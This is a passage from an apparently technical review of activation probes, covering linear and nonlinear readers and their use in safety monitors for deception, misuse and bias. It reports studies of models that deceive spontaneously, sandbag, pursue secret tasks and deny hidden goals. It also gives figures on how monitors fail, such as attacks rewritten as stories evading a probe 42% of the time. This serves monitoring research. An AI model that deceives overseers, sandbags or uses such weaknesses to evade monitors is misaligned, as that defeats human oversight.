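In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) derive a different set of limits from the fact that coordinates are partly arbitrary. Suppose two language models give exactly the same scores to every possible next word, and each computes these scores as weighted sums of its final activation. If those sums lose no information about the activation, and the activations vary in every direction, the two models' final activations must be related by an invertible linear map, possibly with a constant shift if the scores include an offset. Lee and Kondor think a family of probes that can read a concept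 from one of these models should be able to read it from the other.

Some natural families of probes fail this test. Suppose we allow probes to square single entries but not multiply different ones. On the layer (a, b), where each bit is 1 or −1, both squares are always 1, so such a probe can't detect whether the bits differ. If we replace the layer with (a + b, a − b), it holds the same information in other coordinates, but the square of the first entry is now 4 when the bits match and 0 when they differ, so the same kind of probe can detect the difference without error.

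Suppose a family of continuous functions is a finite-dimensional linear space, which means it contains every weighted sum of its members. Lee and Kondor prove that if the family is also stable under all such changes of coordinates, it consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the polynomials of degree 1, and the next family up contains all quadratics. When the researchers embedded XOR in 64 dimensions, linear probes were right 50.1% of the time and quadratic ones 100%. Some concepts need a higher degree. If the days of the week lie on a flat circle, picking out Monday, Wednesday and Friday requires a polynomial of degree 3, because the answer switches six times around the circle.

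The theorem doesn't determine at which degree to stop. It also requires the family to be a linear space. Neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width are stable under changes of coordinates too, but adding two of them gives a network twice as wide, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The argument that two equivalent models differ only by a linear map and a shift applies only to the final layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries, which could justify other probes.

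Even a quadratic probe can compute a concept that the network never computed. Lee and Kondor tested whether probes could detect if a subject and a verb agree in number, taking the two words from different sentences to avoid a confound. They trained linear probes on single words in three Pythia models, then combined the scores for the subject with those for the verb. A linear combination reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, while a single product of two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. (A general quadratic did worse than the single product because it overfitted.) The model never processed the two words together, so it can't have computed whether they agreed; the probe computed that from the number of each word, which the activations contained.

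### The network's own next layer

One reader needs no outside justification, namely the layer that actually comes next. Suppose its units are rectified, which means that each takes a weighted sum and replaces negative values with zero. Two such units are enough to compute whether a and b differ:

|a − b|/2 = max(0, a − b)/2 + max(0, b − a)/2

| a | b | max(0, a − b) | max(0, b − a) | Half their sum |
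|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe on (a, b) has an AUROC of 0.5, but a linear probe on these two units is perfect. Geiger, Harding and Icard use units of this kind in a hand-built network for the task with two pairs. Both units are zero exactly when the two items match, even if the items can take any numerical value. A researcher who probes only one layer could therefore conclude that a network lacks a concept that it computes in the next layer.

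One way to use the next layer as a reader is to train a new layer of the same kind on the activations, which would show what the next layer *could* compute. This standard is generous because one layer with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function, so we at least have to keep the new layer to the width of the real one. Even then, for activations with 4,096 entries and a hidden layer four times as wide, the first set of weights alone contains about 67 million numbers, which leaves plenty of room for memorising.

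Or we could keep the network's own weights and train only a linear probe on the next layer's output. The reader can then use only the nonlinear computation that the network itself does. In the earlier example, two networks share the layer (a, b), but one then computes XOR and the other copies a. The table shows whether each reader can detect whether the bits differ.

| Reader | Network that computes XOR | Network that copies a |
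|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on (a, b) | no | no |
| Quadratic probe on (a, b) | yes | yes |
| New layer trained on (a, b) | yes | yes |
| Network's own next layer, then a linear probe | yes | no |

Only the last reader distinguishes the two networks, because the others see only the layer that they share.

Testing whether a concept becomes linearly decodable after the network's next layer can mislead us. A wide layer with random weights can make XOR linearly decodable by accident, so we need to compare the result with an untrained layer. In a language model, the next layer also includes attention, which brings in information from other words, so a concept that becomes decodable there may not have been in the original activation. Some computations also take several layers, so a concept that isn't linearly decodable after one layer may become so after three.

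We could deal with this by giving the reader more of the network's own layers. If we give it all the remaining layers, the concept has to show up in the output. We are then asking whether the network uses the information, which we can't determine with a probe alone.

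## What linear and nonlinear probes detect in safety monitoring

A safety monitor has to flag the right conversations, whether or not the network uses the information the probe detects. Published monitors for deception, misuse and bias therefore offer a practical test of how much a linear probe can detect and how much more a nonlinear probe can.

### Deception probes in new situations

Models rarely deceive without instruction or pressure, so natural examples are scarce. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got around this by training linear probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceived spontaneously, for example about insider trading. For another probe, they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" after each response,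 and read the activations at that answer. The answer is false only if the response was deceptive, so the probe can read activations from the same word in the same place whatever the conversation is about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, call this probe's results near-perfect.

Later work on the same datasets found that transfer to new situations can be much worse. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) dataset. For comparison, they also trained linear probes on each of the three test situations and scored them on held-out examples. The table gives the AUROC.

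| Test data | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the same situation |
|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

All of these probes are linear, so a nonlinear arrangement can't explain most of the difference between the columns. In each situation, some weighted sum of activations separates deceptive from honest responses fairly well, but training on the role-play data produced a different one.

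Yoo and Skapars found a better direction while still fitting the probe's weights on role-play data alone. They computed the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations and used labelled examples from the new situation to choose a few that transferred well. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose by 0.22 on Insider Trading Report and 0.23 on sandbagging. The original probe had apparently given too much weight to features specific to the role-play scenarios.

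A monitor can't use this search on situations that nobody has labelled. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component and rate how likely it was to generalise, without seeing the new data. The 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC to 0.881 on Insider Trading Report but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. These results come from one layer of one fairly small model. The probes in the right-hand column may also rely on shortcuts specific to their own datasets, so their scores don't prove that they detect deception itself.

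### Probes for Gemini and Claude

A monitor has to make one decision about a whole prompt or conversation, so how it combines activations across tokens can matter more than whether its boundary is linear or nonlinear.

Google's work on Gemini shows this clearly. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest linear probe scores every token and takes the average:

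score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·h_n) / n + b

An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh more heavily. Here, a small nonlinear network first turns each activation hⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. The score is a weighted average of v·yⱼ, where token j has a weight proportional to exp(q·yⱼ) and both v and q are learned in training. Unlike the linear probe, this probe has a curved boundary for each token and a learned rule for combining tokens.

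The researchers trained most of their probes on 3,175 prompts, nearly all short, and included much longer prompts in the tests. Some of the long prompts had a harmful request next to or in the middle of a huge amount of code. Harmless prompts of the same kind averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Reader | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
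|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention over all tokens | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Attention over all tokens, long prompts in training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack because a few harmful tokens hardly change an average over 900,000 tokens. Attention has a milder form of the same problem. If a prompt has 100 harmful tokens and each gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens have 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but 1.6% in a 900,000-token prompt.

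The second linear probe in the table has the same kind of weights as the first, but it keeps a running average of the scores, in which recent tokens count most, and reports the highest value it reaches. That change alone reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. A nonlinear arrangement of the concept therefore did not cause the failure, and the attention probe's curved boundary did little to fix it.

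But taking the highest value creates many more chances for a false alarm. If each of the 900,000 stretches of text in a harmless prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the monitor, 59% of such prompts would set it off. The best compromise in the table applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Including long prompts in the training data worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

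The attention probes were better overall. On a combined error measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, the attention probe with short windows scored 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for the averaging linear probe and 8.6% for the linear probe that takes the highest moving average. We can't tell from the table how much of this gain comes from the curved boundary, because every attention probe has one. On short attacks, where dilution matters least, changing from the averaging linear probe to attention over all tokens reduced the share of attacks missed by less than four percentage points.

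These findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Determined attackers can still evade such probes, since the version with short windows missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by using the probe alone for clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify, although the error bars are wide.

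Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in conversations with Claude. The probe computes one weighted sum over the concatenated activations of every layer. During training, it averages its scores over 16 tokens, so a single odd token can't cause an alarm. The training loss also gives most weight to the places where the score is highest, so that the probe doesn't learn to raise its score on the harmless opening of a conversation that only later becomes harmful.

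The researchers set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4% of recorded attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded. The probe nearly matched a classifier based on a whole language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, while using a tiny fraction of the compute. The probe did worse when it read fewer layers, or when the researchers left out the averaging or the special loss.

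We can't tell from this whether any single layer encodes the concept nonlinearly. If one layer contains (a, b) and the next contains ab, a linear probe that reads both layers can detect whether the bits differ, even though a linear probe on the first layer alone would fail. Reading many layers may also help by averaging out noise.

The system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a linear probe to screen every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. In about 198,000 attempts, people paid to find ways around the system found one serious weakness. This is an impressive result for the combined system, but it doesn't show how well the probe would do alone.

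### Changing only the boundary

To find out what a curved boundary adds, researchers have to give both kinds of reader the same activations, combined in the same way. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, did this with polynomials. They averaged the activations over all tokens of a prompt to get one list z, fitted a linear probe to it, froze its weights and then added further terms:

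score = w₀ + w·z + λ₁(u₁·z)² + λ₂(u₂·z)² + …

Each vector u specifies a direction, and the square makes the boundary curved. One such term, the square of a + b, is enough for the two-bit XOR example. Terms with higher powers are built the same way. A monitor can calculate the linear part first, then calculate the other terms only for prompts where the linear part doesn't give a confident answer.

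On a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, polynomial probes were up to 10% more accurate than linear probes for particular categories of harm in some of the four models tested. This is the best result from many comparisons, so the typical gain must be smaller. The best result would probably show some gain by chance even if the two kinds of probe were equally good.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared four readers on a much harder problem. They collected 163,016 conversations labeled for whether the model's last answer contained a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement the model believes to be false. Two of the readers, a linear probe and a multilayer probe with 256 hidden units, use a single token. Each averages the scores of separate probes for several layers. The other two readers can combine information across tokens and layers. One uses how activations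 vary together over a passage, and the other is a small transformer.

The main test was on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, also a secret task that the user hadn't asked for. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On most of the larger models, all four readers were within 0.05 AUROC of each other. The exception was the agent Kimi K3:

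| Reader | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Linear, one token | 0.89 |
| Multilayer, one token | 0.94 |
| Either reader that combines tokens and layers | 0.98 |

The difference between the first two rows is the clearest evidence here that a curved boundary can help a deception monitor, because both readers have the same input. The further gain in the last row is harder to attribute, because those readers can also compute more complicated functions. Nobody knows why Kimi K3 is different. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected the cause was that its earlier reasoning stays in the conversation, but keeping another model's reasoning in the conversation didn't produce the same pattern.

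The best probes also did slightly better than language models that read the transcript without the agent's reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.977 for the strongest language model. The difference was much larger at a threshold with 1% false alarms. On the agent Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the agent began its secret task than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so both detectors would probably do somewhat worse in use.

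Other comparisons show no reliable benefit from curved decision boundaries. Moustafa and colleagues tested linear and quadratic probes on four kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data. The linear probe had the higher average AUROC in Mistral Small 3.1 (0.47 against 0.42), and the quadratic probe had the higher average in Gemma 2 27B (0.56 against 0.50). Averages this close to 0.5, the chance level, are mostly evidence that neither probe transferred to the new kinds of lies.

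A comparison can also favour nonlinear probes because the linear probe was badly fitted. When Kramár and colleagues tested probes on public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics, attention probes had a median AUROC of 0.975. Their linear probe scored only 0.814, but another linear probe, logistic regression, had reached 0.944 in earlier work. The researchers attribute their linear probe's low score to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. A comparison with only the 0.814 result would greatly overestimate the benefit of a nonlinear probe.

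### How flexible a reader the data can support

A probe with a curved boundary can be a worse monitor than a linear probe if there are too few examples to fit the curve. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes on six language models to detect gender, race, religion or age from sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". They varied the share of sentences that mentioned the attribute (10%, 30% or 100%) and gave the rest random labels. The combinations of model, attribute and share made 72 settings, each with 300 examples.

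| | Linear | Kernel | Multilayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median difference in AUROC from linear | – | −0.068 | −0.015 |
| Settings where it beat linear by more than 0.005 | – | 0 | 4 |
| Settings where it detected the attribute | 69 | 46 | 53 |

The kernel probe classifies an activation by its similarity to the training examples, so it can draw almost any smooth boundary. With 300 examples, this flexibility hurt its performance on balance.

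The reason is a tradeoff between two kinds of error. A reader that is too simple makes mistakes however much data it has, because no boundary of its shape fits. A reader that is too flexible could fit the true boundary, but it also fits accidents of the particular examples it saw. For a score fitted by least squares, the average squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is roughly

m + σ²k/n

Here m is the error of the best possible reader of that type, σ² is the noise variance, k is the number of weights, and n is the number of examples. The approximation holds when n is much larger than k.

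Suppose we have reduced each activation to 20 numbers. A linear probe then has 21 weights, and a full quadratic probe has 231. Let σ² be 0.2, and suppose the true relationship is slightly curved, so that m is 0.01 for the linear probe and zero for the quadratic one.

| Examples | Linear reader | Quadratic reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The quadratic reader has the right shape in both rows, but it becomes the better choice only at about 4,200 examples, and it never would if the relationship were exactly linear. Real activations have far more than 20 entries. The smallest in Hai and Li's study have 768, so even a linear probe had more weights than examples and needed a penalty on large weights.

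This helps reconcile Hai and Li's results with the studies that favour richer probes. The polynomial probes that showed gains were trained on about 69,000 prompts, and the gain on Kimi K3 came from training on about 153,000 conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes kept improving as the training data increased from 3,000 conversations to the full set, with no sign of levelling off. The quadratic probes that showed no consistent advantage had 1,000 examples from the main training dataset. But these studies also differ in their concepts, models and probes, and the attention probes for Gemini did well with only 3,175 prompts. The number of examples is probably only part of the explanation.

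The bias study also gave nonlinear readers little chance to win. When every sentence mentioned the attribute, linear probes already had an AUROC of 1.000 after rounding, which left no room for improvement in 24 of the 72 settings. When only 30% of sentences mentioned it, no reader of any shape could do much better than the linear one. Consider a random pair of sentences, one from each class. Both mention the attribute 9% of the time, and exactly one does 42% of the time. A perfect reader ranks all of these pairs correctly, but it can only guess on the remaining 49%, where neither does. Its AUROC is therefore

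0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755

The linear probes reached 0.67 to 0.73. The study is good evidence that flexible probes do worse when data is scarce. But words like "he" and "she" make the attribute unusually easy to read, so the study doesn't show whether flexible probes would help with a concept that a network encodes nonlinearly.

A team can train both probes on increasingly large portions of its data. If the nonlinear probe starts out worse and then overtakes the linear one, it initially had too little data. If both level off at the same performance, the nonlinear probe's extra flexibility isn't helping.

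### Lies of a different kind

A probe can fail in a new situation because a linear boundary can't separate the concept there, because its training labels were too narrow, or because "deception" isn't a single thing in the model's activations. Training a linear probe on the new situation helps distinguish these explanations. If it succeeds, the concept is linearly decodable there, and the next step is to test whether one linear probe works for both the old and new situations. Yoo and Skapars's results suggest that their probe failed mostly because its training data was narrow, since a few components of the role-play activations gave a direction that worked in both situations.

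Moustafa and colleagues trained probes mainly on a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lies. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral Small 3.1, about two thirds of the way through its layers. The last column is for a linear probe that was trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on and reads the activations at an added follow-up question.

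| Kind of lie | Linear | Quadratic | Linear, trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The AUROC of 0.13 in the last row is much worse than guessing because the probe usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies. Reversing the sign of its weights would raise the AUROC to 0.87, so the direction carries a lot of information about these lies.

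Suppose that lies are on the positive side of some direction in ordinary conversations, and on the negative side when the user asks about something dangerous. Then "deceptive" is the XOR of the side and the situation, much as a disc's colour in OthelloGPT was the XOR of "mine" and whose turn it was. Each kind of lie is linearly decodable by itself, but a single linear probe on those two features can't detect both kinds. The same activations could be described as a nonlinear arrangement of one concept or as two concepts with the same name.

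The direction may not represent deception at all. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lies in dangerous contexts are entangled with the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a probe could easily confuse the two. They also think the artificial training data is partly responsible. A nonlinear probe didn't help, as we should expect if the training data included no examples of the direction reversing. Any probe would need examples from both situations to learn the reversal.

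If different lies need different directions, a team could train several linear probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single probe for all their datasets improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so part of the larger gain may be luck, but tests on synthetic data suggested that someone who knows the type of deception in advance could achieve that gain. The instructions used to create the training data accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train a probe for each.

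A monitor that raises an alarm when any of several linear probes does is nonlinear, because its boundary is made of several flat pieces. Each probe still needs only a modest amount of data, and a reviewer can see which one caused the alarm. But false alarms add up, so five probes that each flag 1% of honest answers could together flag up to 5%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues took the opposite approach, training one reader on 28 families of examples, and it transferred surprisingly well. In all but the smallest of six models, every reader had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for false answers to politically sensitive questions, although the training data didn't focus on such answers. By contrast, Moustafa and colleagues' probes never performed best when trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together. Their training set was much smaller and less varied, which may explain this, but no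 experiment has tested that explanation directly.

The hardest cases for Hollinsworth and colleagues were eight models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The transcript alone doesn't show whether such a denial is false. For five of the models, the transformer reader separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. It reached only 0.81 and 0.83 for two others and 0.63 for the last, which had been trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics.

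Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a knowing falsehood and the probe is right not to flag it. They tested this explanation, which could otherwise easily excuse any failure, much like redefining a concept after a linear probe has missed it. When the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the example also makes the denial contradict the visible text, which is the kind of falsehood the probe had learned to detect.

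Another of the eight models better supports the idea that beliefs can depend on the situation. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to deny this, but to behave like the original model with everyone else. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to other users. The training is an independent reason to expect this difference, since the model has no hidden goal to act on with other users.

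A probe may not have been necessary in these tests, because the information was already available in the models' own output probabilities. The probability that a model, when asked, would label its own answer untruthful had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, about the same as the transformer reader's 0.908.

These results all apply to models with fixed weights, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that further training can change what a probe reads.

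## Which definition of "represents" safety monitoring needs

A team building a deception alarm and a team reporting what its model believes may train the same probe, but they need different evidence. If both say the model "represents" deception, nobody can tell which evidence to ask for. A useful definition therefore has to be specific enough for an experiment to contradict it.

### A claim that can fail

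Lee and colleagues turn their advice to name the model, layer, concept and dataset into such a definition. It adds a loss that measures a probe's errors and a tolerance ε for that loss, and it gives exact conditions for their two kinds of claim:

- **Formation.** Some weights W and offset b predict the label from Wh + b with an average loss of at most ε.
- **Use.** The concept meets the formation condition, and a specified edit to the activation changes the output as a real change in the concept would.

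Suppose the loss is the error rate and the tolerance is 5%. Then, on ordinary games, OthelloGPT linearly represents "mine or yours" at its best layer but doesn't linearly represent "black or white" at any layer. Redefining the concept afterwards doesn't change either result.

Whether a layer counts as representing a concept can depend on the exact tolerance ε. The best linear probe on the two-bit layer (a, b) is wrong on one input in four, so the layer linearly represents whether the bits differ if ε is 25% but not if ε is 24%. The problem is worse for rare concepts. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe with all its weights at zero that always answers "honest" is wrong only 0.01% of the time, which would satisfy almost any tolerance. A researcher therefore has to set ε below the loss of the best constant answer, or choose a loss that penalises missed cases heavily.

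The main omission in Lee and colleagues' definition is the family of readers. They define only *linear* representation, so their definition doesn't cover a concept that only a quadratic probe could read. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) define decodability relative to the activations, the family of readers and the tolerance. They separate it from encoding, which only requires some mutual information. In their example, a quantity M follows a bell curve around zero and the activation is M². The activation carries information about M because it gives the size, but no reader can recover the sign. The best guess for M is therefore always zero, just as it would be without the activation.

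The use condition is also too narrow, because it only applies to linearly decodable concepts. The small recurrent networks that stored sequences by magnitude would fail it, even though they used the stored tokens to repeat the sequence. Su and Zhang instead count a classifier as using a concept if changing the concept itself would change the distribution of the classifier's outputs. This definition applies however the network encodes the concept, but it doesn't identify where in the network the information is.

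A team can combine the two proposals by adding the family of readers to Lee and colleagues' list and applying the use condition to whatever that family can read. It should also state how many examples it used to fit the reader, because the formation condition only requires that good weights exist, and a monitor doesn't help until someone can find them.

### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

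Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, offer a graded scheme from robotics. They studied π0.5, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Their three grades are:

- **Weak decodability.** A linear probe predicts the concept on new data of the kind it was trained on.
- **Strong decodability.** The same probe, without retraining, still predicts the concept after a change to the input that changes the concept's value.
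- **Steerability.** Moving the activation along the probe's weights makes the model act as if the concept had really changed.

Suppose the concept is the height of the object the robot must pick up, and every training instruction mentions a red mug. A probe could score well by always reporting the mug's height. If the instruction changes to "pick up the blue bowl", a probe that has learned the intended concept should report the bowl's height.

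The researchers tested the scheme on task progress, defined as the share of the task's time that remains. A linear probe on the first layer of the language part of the model predicted it with an R² of 0.95. But when they changed "pear" to "apple" in the instruction, the probe's output hardly moved, so it was probably relying on the images rather than the instruction. They then trained another probe on the tenth layer and included swapped instructions, labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. Its response is also weaker evidence than their definition requires, because its training data already included the kind of change meant to be the test.

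To test steerability, they used

edited h = h + (Δ / |w|²) w

where |w| is the length of the weight vector w. This raises the probe's score by exactly Δ. They set Δ to a fifth of the task, but probes on later layers registered no change, and the robot's actions didn't move towards the ones it would take later in the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of edit.

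Even after a thorough failure of this kind, the model might still use the concept. A vector that works for reading a concept may not work for steering. In the small copying network, for example, a probe can read x from the first unit, but steering that unit does nothing. Strong decodability is also incomplete until someone specifies which change to the input the probe must withstand, because a probe may still work after a new instruction but fail with a new camera angle. Both grades, like Lee and colleagues' definition, cover only linear readers.

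The first-layer probe still worked well as an alarm for a stuck robot, even though its estimate didn't depend on the instruction and it couldn't be used to steer the robot. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe's estimate of how much of the task remained with how much should have remained by then, and flagged a run when the robot seemed too far behind. They tested this on runs where the camera images became noisy, blurred, discoloured or partly covered. The alarm's AUROC was 0.960, compared with 0.894 for the better of two detectors trained on other kinds of image damage.

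It would probably miss a different failure. When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten trials. A probe that doesn't take the instruction into account would presumably show normal progress towards the wrong fruit.

### Raising an alarm

An alarm must predict accurately in the situations where a team will use it, whether or not the model uses the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, stress that whether a format is usable depends on the decoder. In their example, a person's retina might represent objects for that person's own brain, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. A safety monitor is in the eavesdropper's position, so the alarm depends on whether the monitor can read a concept, with a nonlinear probe if necessary, and not on whether the model's later layers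 can.

Baker and colleagues make a similar point about brain-computer interfaces. An engineer who wants to control a robotic arm from brain activity needs a signal that a decoder can read, whether or not the brain currently uses that signal to produce behaviour. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) call the corresponding ambition for lie detectors the "weak hope". On this view, a detector can be useful for auditing even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying.

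One objection is that a signal the model doesn't use may not last. Further training could remove it without making the model worse at its tasks, and the alarm would stop working. This is a good reason to retest an alarm whenever the model changes, and perhaps to prefer signals the model uses. But training can also change the direction that represents a concept the model uses, so those signals may not last either.

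The alarm also needs a threshold that works on new data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. They also tested this kind of probe on models trained to lie about hidden behaviours. Its median AUROC was 0.75, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was only 0.52. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary responses separated the two poorly.

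Even a good threshold can produce mostly false alerts if bad cases are rare. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is bad. A million conversations then include 100 bad ones, of which the alarm catches 90. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999. The precision, which is the share of alerts that are real, is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

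Reviewers would have to read about 111 false alerts for every real one.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common bad cases are. It also doesn't determine how many bad cases an alarm will catch at a given false-positive rate. An alarm that gives only a yes or a no, with the rates above, has an AUROC of 0.945. A detector that scores 5.5% of harmless conversations above every bad one and the rest below every bad one has the same AUROC, but it catches nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. A team therefore can't justify deploying a monitor by its AUROC alone.

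Real detectors have milder versions of both problems. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an agent monitor that used activations along with observable information had an AUROC of 0.957 on one benchmark, but it caught only 64% of the bad cases at a threshold certified for 5% false positives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

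Lowering the false-positive rate helps most. If the rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, the alarm in the worked example would raise only 100 false alerts per million conversations, and its precision would be 47%. But to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a team would need about 30,000 harmless test conversations without a single false alert.

A second check with the same error rates would raise precision to about 45%, leaving 81 real alerts and 100 false ones. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but a harmless conversation that triggers one may well trigger the other. Teams could also check only high-value decisions, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests for defences against fraud, because attacks make up a larger share of those cases. The precision a team needs also depends on what an alert does. A precision of 0.9% may be acceptable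 if each alert only starts an automatic check that takes little compute, but not if it locks a user's account.

### Saying what the model believes

Cooney and colleagues call the more ambitious goal the "strong hope". An example is the claim that, with at least 95% probability, a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Suppose someone has fine-tuned a model to say that the sky is green. The model may be lying and still believe the sky is blue, it may now believe the sky is green, or it may have learned the answer as a reflex, without any belief about the sky. A probe that distinguishes this answer from ordinary honest ones doesn't show which of these is true, because it may only be detecting traces of the fine-tuning.

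Before calling an activation a belief, a team should show that the model uses the activation and that the activation can be wrong. Cooney and colleagues trained models to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of them to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it used feminine endings. If editing the activation that seems to encode gender made the endings masculine and left the rest of the translation unchanged, that would be good evidence that the model uses the activation, especially if its other answers changed to match. If the user is a man, we could explain the feminine endings by saying that the unedited activation was wrong about him.

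This may seem to ask too much, since we attribute beliefs to other people without editing their neurons. Hollinsworth and colleagues use criteria that don't require access to activations at all. They say that a model believes a statement if any of these is true:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool's output.
- The model affirms the statement once they remove a pressure to deny it.
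- The model did well in training that required it to learn that the statement is true.

These criteria can support the claim that a *model* believes something, but they don't show that a particular activation is the belief, or that a probe would detect the belief when there is no other evidence of it. A team that relies on a probe in such cases also needs evidence that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

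Testing any belief detector is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues point out. To score the detector, researchers need models whose beliefs they already know, but finding out what a model believes when it says the opposite is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can identify some other way. Cooney and colleagues kept cases where the model's written reasoning revealed its belief. This favored a language model that read the reasoning, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the detectors based on activations or output probabilities.

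Use and possible error are better seen as minimum conditions for belief. A thermostat uses its thermometer, which can be wrong, but few people would say that the thermostat believes the room is cold. A belief should presumably also affect many different kinds of behaviour, as the assumed gender affected translation.

Showing that a model intends to deceive requires still more evidence, because a model can state a falsehood without trying to mislead anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses whether a model playing a deceptive character is really deceiving anyone, and how testing for statements the model believes are false might avoid the question of intent. A probe validated this way can support the claim that a model said something it believed was false, but not that it meant to deceive.

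### Changing behaviour through the concept

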